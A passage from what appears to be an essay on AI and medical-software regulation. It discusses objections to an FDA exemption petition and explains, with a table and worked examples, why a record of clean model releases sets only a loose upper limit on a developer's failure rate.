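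Most of the public comments opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology (2026) commented that, in the view of many radiologists, one clearance does not show that a company's quality system is mature enough for other products. It suggested that, if the FDA granted the exemption, the agency could first assess each maker's readiness or carry out a targeted audit. The agency could also require makers to join an independent national registry that compares how well their software performs in different hospitals. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in the idea, but the suggestion is a good one because these changes would have required evidence about the company and continuing evidence about its products.

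The college also warned that the exemption would shift work to hospitals. If the FDA stopped checking the software before release, someone at each hospital would have to make sure it worked, and small practices often lack the staff and money for this. A regulator can therefore reduce its own workload without reducing how much checking is needed overall.

### What a clean record can show

A developer that has released 20 models without a serious failure might argue that this record is better evidence than any appraisal, and that a regulator need not worry about the next model.

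A record of 20 releases without a serious failure is useful but limited evidence, because it is still reasonably consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14 percent per release. Suppose that every release has the same unknown chance of a serious failure, *p*, and that releases are independent. The chance of 20 releases without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^20, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, a run of 20 clean releases would happen less than one time in 20.

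The table shows this upper limit for records of different lengths, and how long each record would take to build at Anthropic's 2026 pace of one model launch every 24 days.

| Releases without a serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95 percent confidence) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent | About 10 weeks |
| 20 | 14 percent | About 16 months |
| 60 | 4.9 percent | About 4 years |
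| 300 | 1 percent | About 20 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent | About 197 years |

If a long record of releases contains no failures, dividing three by the number of releases gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The same rule applies to repeated tests of one model. Developers release models often enough to make product review burdensome, but far too rarely to establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

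The upper limit is not the most likely failure rate, and a developer could fairly object to a regulator that treated it as one. Suppose the regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a failure rate of 1 percent, or careless, with a rate of 10 percent. A careful developer has an 82 percent chance of 20 clean releases, and a careless one has a 12 percent chance. After 20 clean releases, the regulator should be about 87 percent confident that the developer is careful. That would be a good reason to review its products less closely than a competitor's, but not to stop reviewing them.

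Whether to count conversations or releases as evidence depends on the kind of fault. For faults that appear at random in a small share of conversations, each conversation is a trial, and one popular model can provide a great deal of evidence in a day. Other faults belong to the model as a whole, such as a new ability to break into computer networks. A model with that ability has it in every conversation, whether or not anyone asks for it, so a million conversations with one model still amount to a single trial.

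The calculation also assumes that the regulator would learn of every failure. If people notice only half of them, a clean record of 20 releases is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 28 percent. This matters most for harms that are hard to trace to a model, such as bad medical advice that a patient never mentions to a doctor.

A developer could improve its record by making many trivial releases. If it corrected a date in a system prompt 3,000 times, the arithmetic would give a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but those releases would provide almost no evidence about the safety of a new model. The regulator should count only releases that could plausibly have failed in a serious way.

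The assumption that releases are alike causes the most trouble. An airliner's design may stay much the same for years while thousands of aircraft make millions of flights, so its past is a good guide to its future. But AI developers release new models largely because those models can do things the old ones couldn't. Suppose 17 of a developer's 20 clean releases could only answer questions, while the last three could also operate a computer. If the next model will operate computers too, the regulator has three relevant releases rather than 20, and the upper limit rises from 14 percent to 63 percent. If the next model is the first that can work unsupervised for a week, there may be no relevant releases at all.
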